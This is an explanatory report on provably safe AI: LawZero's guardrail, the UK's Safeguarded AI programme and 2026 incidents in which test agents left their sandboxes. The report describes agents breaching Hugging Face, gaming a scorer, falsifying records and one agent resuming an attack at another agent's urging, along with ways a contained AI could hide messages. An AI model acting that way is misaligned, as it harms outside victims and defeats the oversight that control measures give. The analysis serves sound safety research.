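Suppose all possible predictors are sorted into groups whose members have about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. After training, the dangerous share of every group is at most C × R, so the overall share can't be higher. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million.

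The difficult part is showing that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harm, and R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, where the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

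They do not rely on that independence, and the figure offers little reassurance, because a single bias, such as a tendency to rate friendly messages as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. They propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, though an empty search would not prove it.

The safety case also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so it doesn't cover hazards the data don't reveal. It assumes that many acceptable answers won't together cause serious harm, and it leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee" and says that work on agents is under way. It also claims that there is no trade-off between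 accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor's honesty, but the guardrail still withholds answers, and a stricter threshold withholds more.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. If the filter has to be as intelligent as the AI it guards, it is unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted AI. One possible answer is that companies already sell agents and are unlikely to withdraw them, so a guardrail could reduce the harm those agents do in the meantime.

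Bengio accepts that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. According to TRT World, he hopes a demonstration will convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a guardrail trained at the scale of the leading models. They would probably have to pay again for each more capable generation of agents, and a company that sells agents without a guardrail would avoid the expense.

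## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, from the 2022 plan to 2026

LawZero still needs a funder for a full-scale guardrail. The UK government has been paying for research on verified safeguards since 2024. Its research agency, ARIA, has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The programme is the largest attempt so far to build the tools that guaranteed safe AI needs. David Dalrymple designed it and directed it until 2026. By then ARIA had cancelled two large parts of the programme, and Dalrymple had given up the political assumption behind it.

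### The 2022 plan

Dalrymple published the original plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in 2022 under his online name, davidad. He wanted a coalition to use very powerful AI to protect the world from badly made AI, without having to trust the AI it used.

He divided the job among separate systems. Some would help people write a world model and state which outcomes they wanted or feared. Another would search for a plan that did well in the model, while a verified simulator looked for ways the plan could go wrong. A "bargaining solver" would find a compromise between the people affected, and their representatives would vote on whether to carry it out. The system that then acted would run for a limited time, perhaps some decades.

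The plan rested on four hypotheses:

- People can understand a world model that is accurate enough for the job.
- They can list features of the future such that avoiding all of them would very probably keep humanity safe.
- AI can help prove that a plan avoids them, soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to adopt the method.
- A time limit can stop the AI from fixing the future permanently.

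Dalrymple expected people to discover a false hypothesis before they deployed anything, so that the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible if the problem is that nobody can find a proof, because people would notice. It is less plausible if the list of features is incomplete, because a plan could pass every check and still cause a harm nobody had listed.

As one commenter restated the core of the plan, the world model would be a large set of possible models, and for any trick a hostile AI might try, at least one model in the set would predict the damage. A plan that relied on the trick would then fail the proof. The commenter thought that finding a useful plan that passes might be as hard as building a safe, highly capable AI, and that an AI clever enough to find such a plan could also search the theorem for gaps.

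### What ARIA set out to build

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) turned the plan into a programme with three technical areas, each meant to disprove an objection he often heard.

| Area in 2024 | Objection to disprove | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Continues with a wider scope, under the name "Tooling" |
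| Machine learning: AI that writes models and proofs, and controllers that people can verify | Provably safe AI would perform too poorly to compete | Main phase cancelled |
| Applications: working systems in real industries | Nobody would use it | Main phase for physical industries cancelled, cybersecurity projects funded instead |

In April 2025, nine UK research teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Dalrymple wanted fields where scientists already understand the individual parts and the difficulty is that there are so many of them. Pharmaceutical supply chains fit this description. Suppose a distributor wants an AI to decide which warehouse sends which drugs to which hospital. With invented figures, the gatekeeper workflow would go like this:

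1. Experts and AI assistants write a world model, which covers delivery times, how fast drugs spoil and how demand varies. Where nobody knows the odds, such as for the closure of a port, the model contains a range. Other experts audit it.
2. They write a specification, for example that the chance of a hospital running out of insulin in any month stays below 1 in 10,000.
3. Developers adapt a large AI model into a neural network for this one job. Whenever the verifier finds a case where the network fails, they add that case to its training.
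4. Another AI searches for a proof that the network meets the specification. It produces a *certificate*, which is evidence that a simple program can check.
5. The people affected review the guarantee and decide whether to release the system.
6. Once the system is running, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If the verifier can't approve the network's next decision, a more conservative backup controller takes over.

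For the second step, Dalrymple suggested limiting the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This partly answers the externality objection. If the AI moves scarce insulin from one hospital to another, patients at the first hospital count as harmed, provided the model includes them.

He also saw a danger in success, because a reliable method for making AI follow any specification would also work for harmful ones. He wrote that the machine-learning research would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents, so he wanted a single, highly secure UK institution to do that research. The call for proposals that ARIA later issued kept this condition, with measures against leaks of models and algorithms.

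### Why rivals were supposed to cooperate

Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would make it rational for the leading AI powers to use only AI with quantitative safety guarantees until the world had defences against rogue AI. He thought they might agree if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and they could meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would bring.

His appendix contains a simple model of that choice. Let T be the number of years of restriction and α₀ the share of unrestricted AI's value that people can still get during those years. He discounts future income by 5.33% a year, so income a year from now is worth γ = 1/1.0533 as much as income today. The share of total value that the careful path preserves is then:

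α = γᵀ + (1 − γᵀ) × α₀

The first term is the value of everything after the restriction ends, and the second is what people earn while it lasts.

| Case in Dalrymple's model | T | α₀ | Value preserved (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 23% |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 54% |
| What would then be true | 10 years | 16.9% | 66% |

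The waiting time matters more than the income. Even if restricted AI earned nothing for ten years, the careful path would preserve 59% of the value. This partly answers a reader of the thesis who doubted that 5% of the value would tempt anyone and expected the plan to need worldwide enforcement as well.

Whether two rivals cooperate also depends on how dangerous they think unrestricted AI is. The next table uses Dalrymple's model with invented numbers. Winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0. The careful path preserves 66% of the value and has a 1% risk of an accident. A careful player always loses to one that races, and the loser of a race gets half as much as the winner.

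| Risk of an accident with unrestricted AI | Both careful | Racing against a careful rival | Both race | Careful against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

If the risk is 50%, a player whose rival is careful does best by being careful too, so an agreement can last (a *stag hunt*). At 20%, both would do better under an agreement than in a race, but each gains by breaking it (a *prisoner's dilemma*). At 5%, both would rather race than be careful together. The agreement in Dalrymple's plan therefore needed both a method that worked and rivals who believed the danger was great.

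### The change of course

ARIA announced on 28 November 2025 that it would drop the second phase of the machine-learning area. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to pay a team to teach AI the skills the workflow needed, but now thought commercial models would soon acquire many of them anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

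According to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 rewrite of the programme thesis, ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to the toolkit. The toolkit, originally meant for controlling physical systems, would now also be used to verify software and hardware and to audit groups of AI agents.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. He thought AI could make it faster and cheaper to verify the software that protects these systems. An earlier US military research programme had shown that formally verified software could withstand expert attackers, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

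ARIA then cancelled the main phase of applications in physical industries as well. The programme was meant to show a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available. ARIA concluded that events had disproved this. Existing projects could finish, but new funding would go mainly to cybersecurity, where the need was more urgent and results would come sooner.

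These decisions leave the programme's boldest claim largely untested. ARIA dropped the machine-learning phase because it seemed unnecessary, so the decision isn't evidence against the method. But people could already verify systems like firewalls and operating systems before the programme began, as seL4 shows. The hard question was whether anyone could model a hospital supply chain or a power grid well enough, and fewer teams are now working on it. Ammann hopes to return to such systems as the tools improve.

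### A containment vessel for untrusted AI

Dalrymple described the current version of the idea in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He compared unsafe AI to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside an engineered "containment vessel". The AI works in a sealed computing environment and makes an *artefact*, such as a program, an engineering design or a small neural network. It must also prove that the artefact meets stated criteria. People take the artefact out only after a checker has accepted the proof, and the AI stays inside.

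ARIA published a written version of the same idea, in which Dalrymple describes using general-purpose AI "to construct guaranteeable domain-specific AI systems". The guarantee covers only the domain-specific system, and a small network with a single job is much easier to verify than a general-purpose model.

This approach works best for artefacts that can do very little. Dalrymple gives the example of a factory that makes protective masks for a pandemic. The proof would only have to show that the factory's robots make masks and not something else, such as drones. It would not have to show that a genetic sequence is harmless, a task Dickson thought hopeless for DNA machines.

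World models are still necessary for artefacts that affect the physical world. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that people often mistake such a model for a simulator. He wants one that can support a proof that, for example, the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. Such a proof doesn't require forecasting the weather. It might be too complicated for anyone to read, and might use neural networks to approximate solutions to physical equations. That is acceptable if a checker can bound the error, because checking a proposed solution is often much easier than finding one. The underlying assumptions would be ordinary science, written in symbols that people can inspect.

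Dalrymple considers the container the easy part. AI companies have strong reasons to protect their models from spies, and he thinks the resulting security could contain even a superintelligent AI for another 20 or 30 years. The harder part is getting useful work out of an AI that nobody can safely talk to, since a hostile one might persuade its keepers to release it.

### One provably best answer

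Even a proven artefact could carry a hidden message, for example in the engraving on a mask, unless it is provably the only correct solution. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution how people could write a problem that has only one. They rank a long list of criteria, and each new criterion breaks the ties that the earlier ones left:

X₀ = all artefacts that meet the requirements

Xₖ = the members of Xₖ₋₁ that score best on criterion k

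The list is long enough when only one artefact remains.

Suppose an AI has to schedule the water tank's valve to be open for exactly 10 of the next 60 minutes. About 75 billion schedules do this. If the AI may pick any of them, its choice can carry 36 bits of information, enough to spell out a seven-letter word for an accomplice who watches the valve. If the owner adds the criterion that the valve should open as few times as possible, the 10 minutes have to be consecutive, which leaves 51 schedules and fewer than 6 bits. A second criterion, that the valve should open as early as possible, leaves only one schedule, so the AI can no longer send a message through its choice.

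For a real product, the list would be much longer. Dalrymple imagines about 50 criteria for a mask, with cost, weight and filtering efficiency ahead of some that nobody cares about, such as the smoothest surface and the most uniform curvature. These come last and only break ties, so they never make the mask worse in a way that matters.

The AI can still refuse to answer, which conveys up to one bit. It could also send a signal by choosing when to answer, so operators would need to release every answer at a fixed time. Even a unique artefact can have many valid proofs, and the AI could send a signal by choosing among them, so the checker should report only whether the proof is valid and keep its text away from people and other AIs.

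The greatest difficulty is probably the proof. The AI can show that a mask is safe by reasoning about one design, but to show that it is the best, the AI has to rule out every other design that meets the requirements. This is easy for the valve, but it could be impractical for a microchip or a drug trial even when a proof of safety is feasible.

Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind, where people could write a specification with a unique solution, generate 5% to 12% of GDP. He gave no calculation for this. The interview transcript was generated automatically, but the show's written notes contain the same range. He acknowledges that this is far less than unrestricted AI could offer. The range is also close to the 5% minimum in his 2024 thesis, although a share of today's GDP is different from a share of the value that AI might create.

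### What existed by December 2026

Dalrymple announced in April 2026 that he was stepping down as director, and he became a technical adviser to the programme. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, succeeded him. The programme was due to end in late 2027, so most of its promised results were still to come.

The theory is the most advanced part of the programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 18 theory projects in September 2026, and at least seven had closed. Together, the projects are supposed to produce one "dissertation-length" definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that a document of hundreds of pages would be published in September. On 24 September, ARIA still described it as an intended output, and the copy of ARIA's programme page from 23 November did not mention it. It may have been published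 elsewhere.

The software is at an earlier stage. Its main component is Kolm, a database that is also a *proof assistant*, a program that helps users write proofs and checks them. Dalrymple expects progress to come from very large numbers of AIs working together, so Kolm is meant to let many of them work on parts of the same proof at once and to check each addition. It is also meant to accept proofs from Lean, a widely used proof assistant. At the time of the interview, some early code was on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Dalrymple expected useful tools by the end of 2027. ARIA had budgeted £14.2 million for this platform and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

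The pharmaceutical project shows how much work comes before any proof. Its team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains. The team then built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising uses, according to ARIA. In *Safeguarded AI*, HASH's chief executive, Vilkinsons (2026), reports that the company is testing its tools with industrial firms. He describes extending HASH's platform to provide "probabilistic proofs of safety" as future work. HASH receives money from ARIA and sells the platform, so independent results would be more convincing.

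ARIA has also given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. Under ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the work runs in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent "red team" attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. The first projects were due to start on 1 September, so they could have finished only one cycle by the beginning of December.

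ARIA had not reported a deployed system with a quantitative safety guarantee by late November. It had always aimed to have one by the end of the programme, so the absence isn't a failure, but Dalrymple's claim that the method works is still a forecast.

### The premise that failed

Dalrymple still thinks the method is technically feasible for narrow uses where people can reliably check the specification. But he no longer believes that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt it, a premise he told The Cognitive Revolution he held from 2022 until 2025.

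Time was part of the problem. In 2022, he predicted that the method would take 5 to 10 years, which meant it would be ready between 2027 and 2032. Some colleagues thought this was absurdly optimistic. He now thinks the method would already have to be ready to keep a dangerous superintelligence from being released.

He also blames a reported Chinese project to make advanced chips without equipment from ASML, the Dutch company whose machines leading chipmakers depend on. Whether or not the project succeeds, China's leaders have reason to believe it will, so he no longer expects them to agree to slow down.

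The remaining reason follows from his model. He says people's estimates of the danger have fallen since about 2024, and some companies and governments would now rather race than have everyone slow down together, which is the bottom row of the payoff table. His own estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from above 70% in 2022 to below 5%, largely because he came to think that AI models were becoming wise. He says his evidence comes from his own conversations with them and that he can't pass it on to others.

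There were signs of this change before the interview. In January 2026, Mint reported that he had told *The Guardian* that economic pressure would probably leave too little time for a science of reliable AI, and that the next best thing was to "control and mitigate the downsides". Ammann is more reserved, writing only that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely".

Dalrymple still thinks the US and China could agree to restrict the most powerful models to vetted organisations, because each could go on competing. He also thinks a major warning event might revive interest in a general slowdown.

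### AIs that check one another's proofs

The revised aim assumes that rogue AI will exist and that people can no longer prevent it. Dalrymple also expects many well-behaved AIs, and wants them to form a defensive coalition. He thinks they would cooperate more easily than rogue AIs because their aims are similar, while each rogue AI has its own. But the well-behaved AIs would need a way to rely on one another's work, which the programme's tools could provide.

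Suppose an AI that defends a hospital network receives repaired software from another company's AI and can't tell whether the sender is honest. If the software comes with a proof that it never sends patient records outside the network, the hospital's AI can check the proof and install the software without trusting the sender. Ammann's profile at MATS, a research training programme, similarly describes her work as the foundations for "independently verifiable claims" about AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

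The example also shows a gap in the plan. A rogue AI can write a valid proof as well as an honest AI can, so a proof can show that the software is sound but not that the sender has good intentions. Proofs can therefore help a coalition share tools safely, but not decide whom to admit. For that decision, Dalrymple relies on his belief that most AIs will be good.

This is a large change from the containment vessel, which is useful because it assumes nothing about the AI inside. Ammann stays closer to the original idea and wants tools that work without blind trust in AI. But she notes that how much AI agents can help people depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are, and she lists this among the programme's open questions.

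### Outside costs and the years after 2027

One condition for a safety bubble is that enough other systems are inside one too. Dalrymple gave up on that condition when he gave up on worldwide adoption. The programme instead aims to strengthen what a rogue AI might attack, rather than enclose every AI.

That answer is better for outsiders in one respect, because the toolkit will be open source and a verified firewall at a water company would also protect the company's customers. ARIA puts the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year and estimates that 30% to 40% of it comes from attacks on code alone. By the same estimate, perfect software would leave the other 60% to 70%, which comes from attacks that involve methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with suppliers. Criminals would probably use these methods more if software became harder to attack.

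Ammann acknowledges the externality objection. She asks how to keep the technology's downsides from being "left as externalities", and how people affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable. ARIA funds research on this, but she presents it as an open problem. Neither she nor Dalrymple accepts that harm to outsiders is a reason to abandon guarantees. Dalrymple dropped the premise of worldwide adoption because rivals would refuse to take part. Even if they all agreed, somebody would still have to decide whose losses go into the specification.

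ARIA warns applicants that a specification may be incomplete, that the description of possible attackers may omit real routes of attack, and that assumptions in the trusted base may fail once a system is in use, so it pays for a red team. But the cybersecurity projects end in November 2027 and the whole programme ends in December 2027. Ammann says she has yet to work out, among other things, how the toolkit will later be maintained, documented and governed. World models would need even more labour. Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI, auditing the scientific assumptions behind them.

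Neither accepts that upkeep must remain as expensive as it was for seL4. Ammann wants the toolkit to record every version of a model, recheck only what a change affects, and raise an alarm when new data no longer fit the model. If AI agents can then repair the broken proofs, much less skilled labour would be needed. Somebody would still have to notice that a warehouse had replaced its refrigerators and enter the new temperatures in the model.

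## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026: who bore the cost

Dalrymple imagined a containment vessel for an AI that nobody trusts. AI companies already need something similar, because they test how well a model can break into computers before they release it. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other people's computers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's environment as tested and validated, which is weaker than proven. No known account describes any of these environments as formally verified, so the incidents don't show that a proof failed. They still provide evidence about the outside conditions a guarantee depends on, the upkeep it needs and the burden it places on outsiders.

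### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text to show that it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the test in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that should have kept the agents from reaching the internet or each other.

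Both barriers failed. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had set up themselves. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

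The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving anything, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it as well. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the answers, according to a summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the text had been obtained, so the attack was pointless.

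Of the agents that recognised that the attack was outside their task, some refused to take part and others carried on. One agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which made the boundary much harder to hold. If each agent independently had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would find it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If the agents could also share what they found, the others could then use the same gap.

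### Eight weeks of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

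On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a service many of them shared. OpenAI took the service offline, found that agents had gained control of it, repaired the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. The people who led the repair hadn't understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

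They had treated the crash as a fault in one service, but it was also evidence that agents could reach each other, which violated an outside condition of the test. The DeepMind reviewers call for defined events that trigger a new assessment of a safety case, which addresses this kind of mistake.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and it published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and by 20 July, twelve days after the agents had regained internet access, it had connected them to the attack.

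OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests.

Much of this timeline comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues worked there for six days and looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text, though they say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions.

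### Who did the repairs

The costs spread well beyond the two companies.

| Who | Damage or extra work |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and brought in forensic specialists. |
| Hugging Face's users | Agents used credentials that some users had accidentally exposed. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review their accounts. |
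| Customers of two other online services | Agents used one customer's account to store material and took over another's application to launch attacks. |
| The maker of the shared service | It had to repair previously unknown flaws in its product. |
| OpenAI | Agents gained control of a research cluster. OpenAI rebuilt it, stopped tests and training, and moved staff to security and safety work. |
| METR and Redwood Research | Three researchers investigated. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. |

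Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes teams working around the clock, with more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. Neither Hugging Face nor its users had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, although the company's systems had flaws and some users had left credentials in public view.

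OpenAI also bore a large share of the burden. It calls the delays to its research significant but gives no figure. Its account of the response covers staff, security and delayed training, but mentions no compensation for Hugging Face.

Safety filters on commercial AI models also made Hugging Face's work harder. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. A smaller victim might not have had the hardware or expertise to do this. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack, but it doesn't conclude that providers should drop their filters.

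This is an example of an externality from a safety boundary that works as designed. A filter that inspects only the text of a request has the same weakness as a DNA machine that inspects only the sequence, since neither can detect the user's intent. Letting approved defenders through would help, but someone would have to verify their identity quickly enough for this to be useful during an attack.

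Testing also benefits outsiders. OpenAI uses ExploitGym to learn which safeguards a model needs before release, and it reported the flaws its agents found in the shared service, which also helped the service's other users. The public would be worse off if companies released untested models, but that is a reason to make tests safer, not to leave the victims to pay.

### Misconfigured tests and late disclosures

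Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models had published software that ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI had another breach in September, when a model in training exploited a network configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

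| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, from April | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should have held | Agents stay off the internet and apart from each other | Models attack only test targets | The model stays off the internet |
| What failed | A shared service had unknown flaws and let agents see traces of each other | The evaluations' configuration | The network's configuration |
| How it came to light | Hugging Face detected the attack | Anthropic disclosed it in July | OpenAI's monitors caught it |
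| Outsiders affected | Hugging Face, its users and customers of two other services | Three organisations | No victim reported |

In two of the three cases, the weak point was a setting rather than an unknown flaw. Configuration is an ordinary outside condition, but people change it often, and a single mistake can make an otherwise sound design fail.

Outsiders sometimes learned about incidents late or by accident. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials knew about it but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident. It acknowledged some other cases, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after outsiders had reported them. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese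 company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

Late disclosure itself harms outsiders, who can't replace a stolen credential if they don't know it was stolen. It also makes the known cases a poor basis for estimating how often a boundary fails. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Many of these incidents took place inside the boundary, and nobody knows how many incidents the count leaves out.

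On 16 September, OpenAI began a scheme to publish such cases regularly, starting with six. It said the reports didn't show how common the behaviour was or how severe it could be.

### Pauses and monitors

OpenAI spent the following months rebuilding the boundary. By 25 July, it had stopped all work with the internal model that led the attack. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and, according to its *Path to Astra*, restarted it on 28 August.

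Some of the extra work for OpenAI is permanent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. If the alert concerns a critical boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they have to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, they could let the run continue without establishing that it was harmless.

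When OpenAI replayed the July records with its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight about that attack. The September breach is better evidence that the monitors work, since they caught it while it was happening. It also shows that the rebuilt boundary still had a gap two months later.

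On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline training and testing environment that the company had attacked with its strongest models. Those models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better for a company's own red team to find such gaps than for Hugging Face to do so, but the results give little reason to think the red team found them all.

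By 18 November, OpenAI had concluded that training its most advanced models responsibly meant giving them no live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models now attack the containment continuously, and the company no longer relies on a sandbox alone. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. Maintaining safety therefore also burdened customers, who had to wait for the model, but it benefited people whom an unsafe release might have harmed.

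### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. OpenAI calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

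Safety cases usually support a decision to release or operate a system, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during training and testing, before the company had made any such decision. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should:

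- check training tasks for faults and penalise models that cheat;
- attack the sandbox and every service the model can touch, using models from the same training run;
- keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter;
- set up live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

The July incident gives reasons for most of these. For example, agents that believed the scorer would read their records looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. If the AI can edit the records that a safety case relies on, that evidence is reliable only to the extent that the AI is honest.

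The guidelines have two large gaps. They cover only reinforcement learning, not models that OpenAI or its customers are using, though OpenAI has other controls for those. They are also voluntary, and OpenAI names only its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board as overseers of its safety decisions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. These researchers would speak for Hugging Face and other potential victims, whose interests an internal review may overlook.

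### Public plans for helping victims

On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents. The procedures would cover how to contain an incident and how to support the people it affects, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Narayan mentioned an incident in Australia in which an OpenAI agent, while looking for information about public spending on medicines, accessed information on a government website without authorisation. Australia's government was not aware of any access to personal medical records.

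Narayan announced a plan to develop procedures, and The Tribune didn't report who would pay for the support. If the government pays, the cost moves from the victim to taxpayers, and developers have no more reason than before to prevent the next incident. Requiring the developer to pay would give developers more reason to prevent incidents, but victims would first have to find out whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face could not determine this from its own records, and its public notice left open which model the attacker had used.

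The UK government is also strengthening its own defences. Two pilot projects used advanced AI to find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in its systems, and a monitoring service has cut the time to repair known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. This work protects people against human criminals as well as stray agents, so only part of its cost is due to AI.

### What a proof would have added

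The proof in *Containment Verification* holds whatever the AI tries to do, as long as the verified framework is the agent's only way to affect anything outside. The rules Moon and Varshney verified let the agent read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps.

OpenAI's agents had a much wider choice of actions. Depending on the task, they could run programs, use a command line and install software. Moon and Varshney warn that their guarantee becomes nearly worthless with tools like these, because the permitted action is then "run this program" and the theorem doesn't cover what the program does. A shorter list of tools would strengthen the guarantee, but testers can't measure how well an AI hacks if it can only read files in one folder.

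A proof for such a test would therefore have to be about the surrounding network. Engineers could try to prove, for example, that no data can pass from the test cluster to the internet. If the proof covered every service the agents could reach, and the real system matched the model used in the proof, the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face from there. Engineers would have had to list those services to write the model, which might have drawn attention to the one that failed. OpenAI now pursues the same property by cutting off the whole cluster. This also makes the property easier to state and check, because there are no permitted connections to distinguish from forbidden ones. However, it prevents agents from using live websites in training.

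Keeping the agents from communicating is harder. It would take a proof like seL4's confidentiality theorem, showing that nothing one agent does changes what another can observe. The agents built their first message board without exploiting any flaw, because the shared service wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Proving the service correct would not have prevented the message board unless the specification had required that separation.

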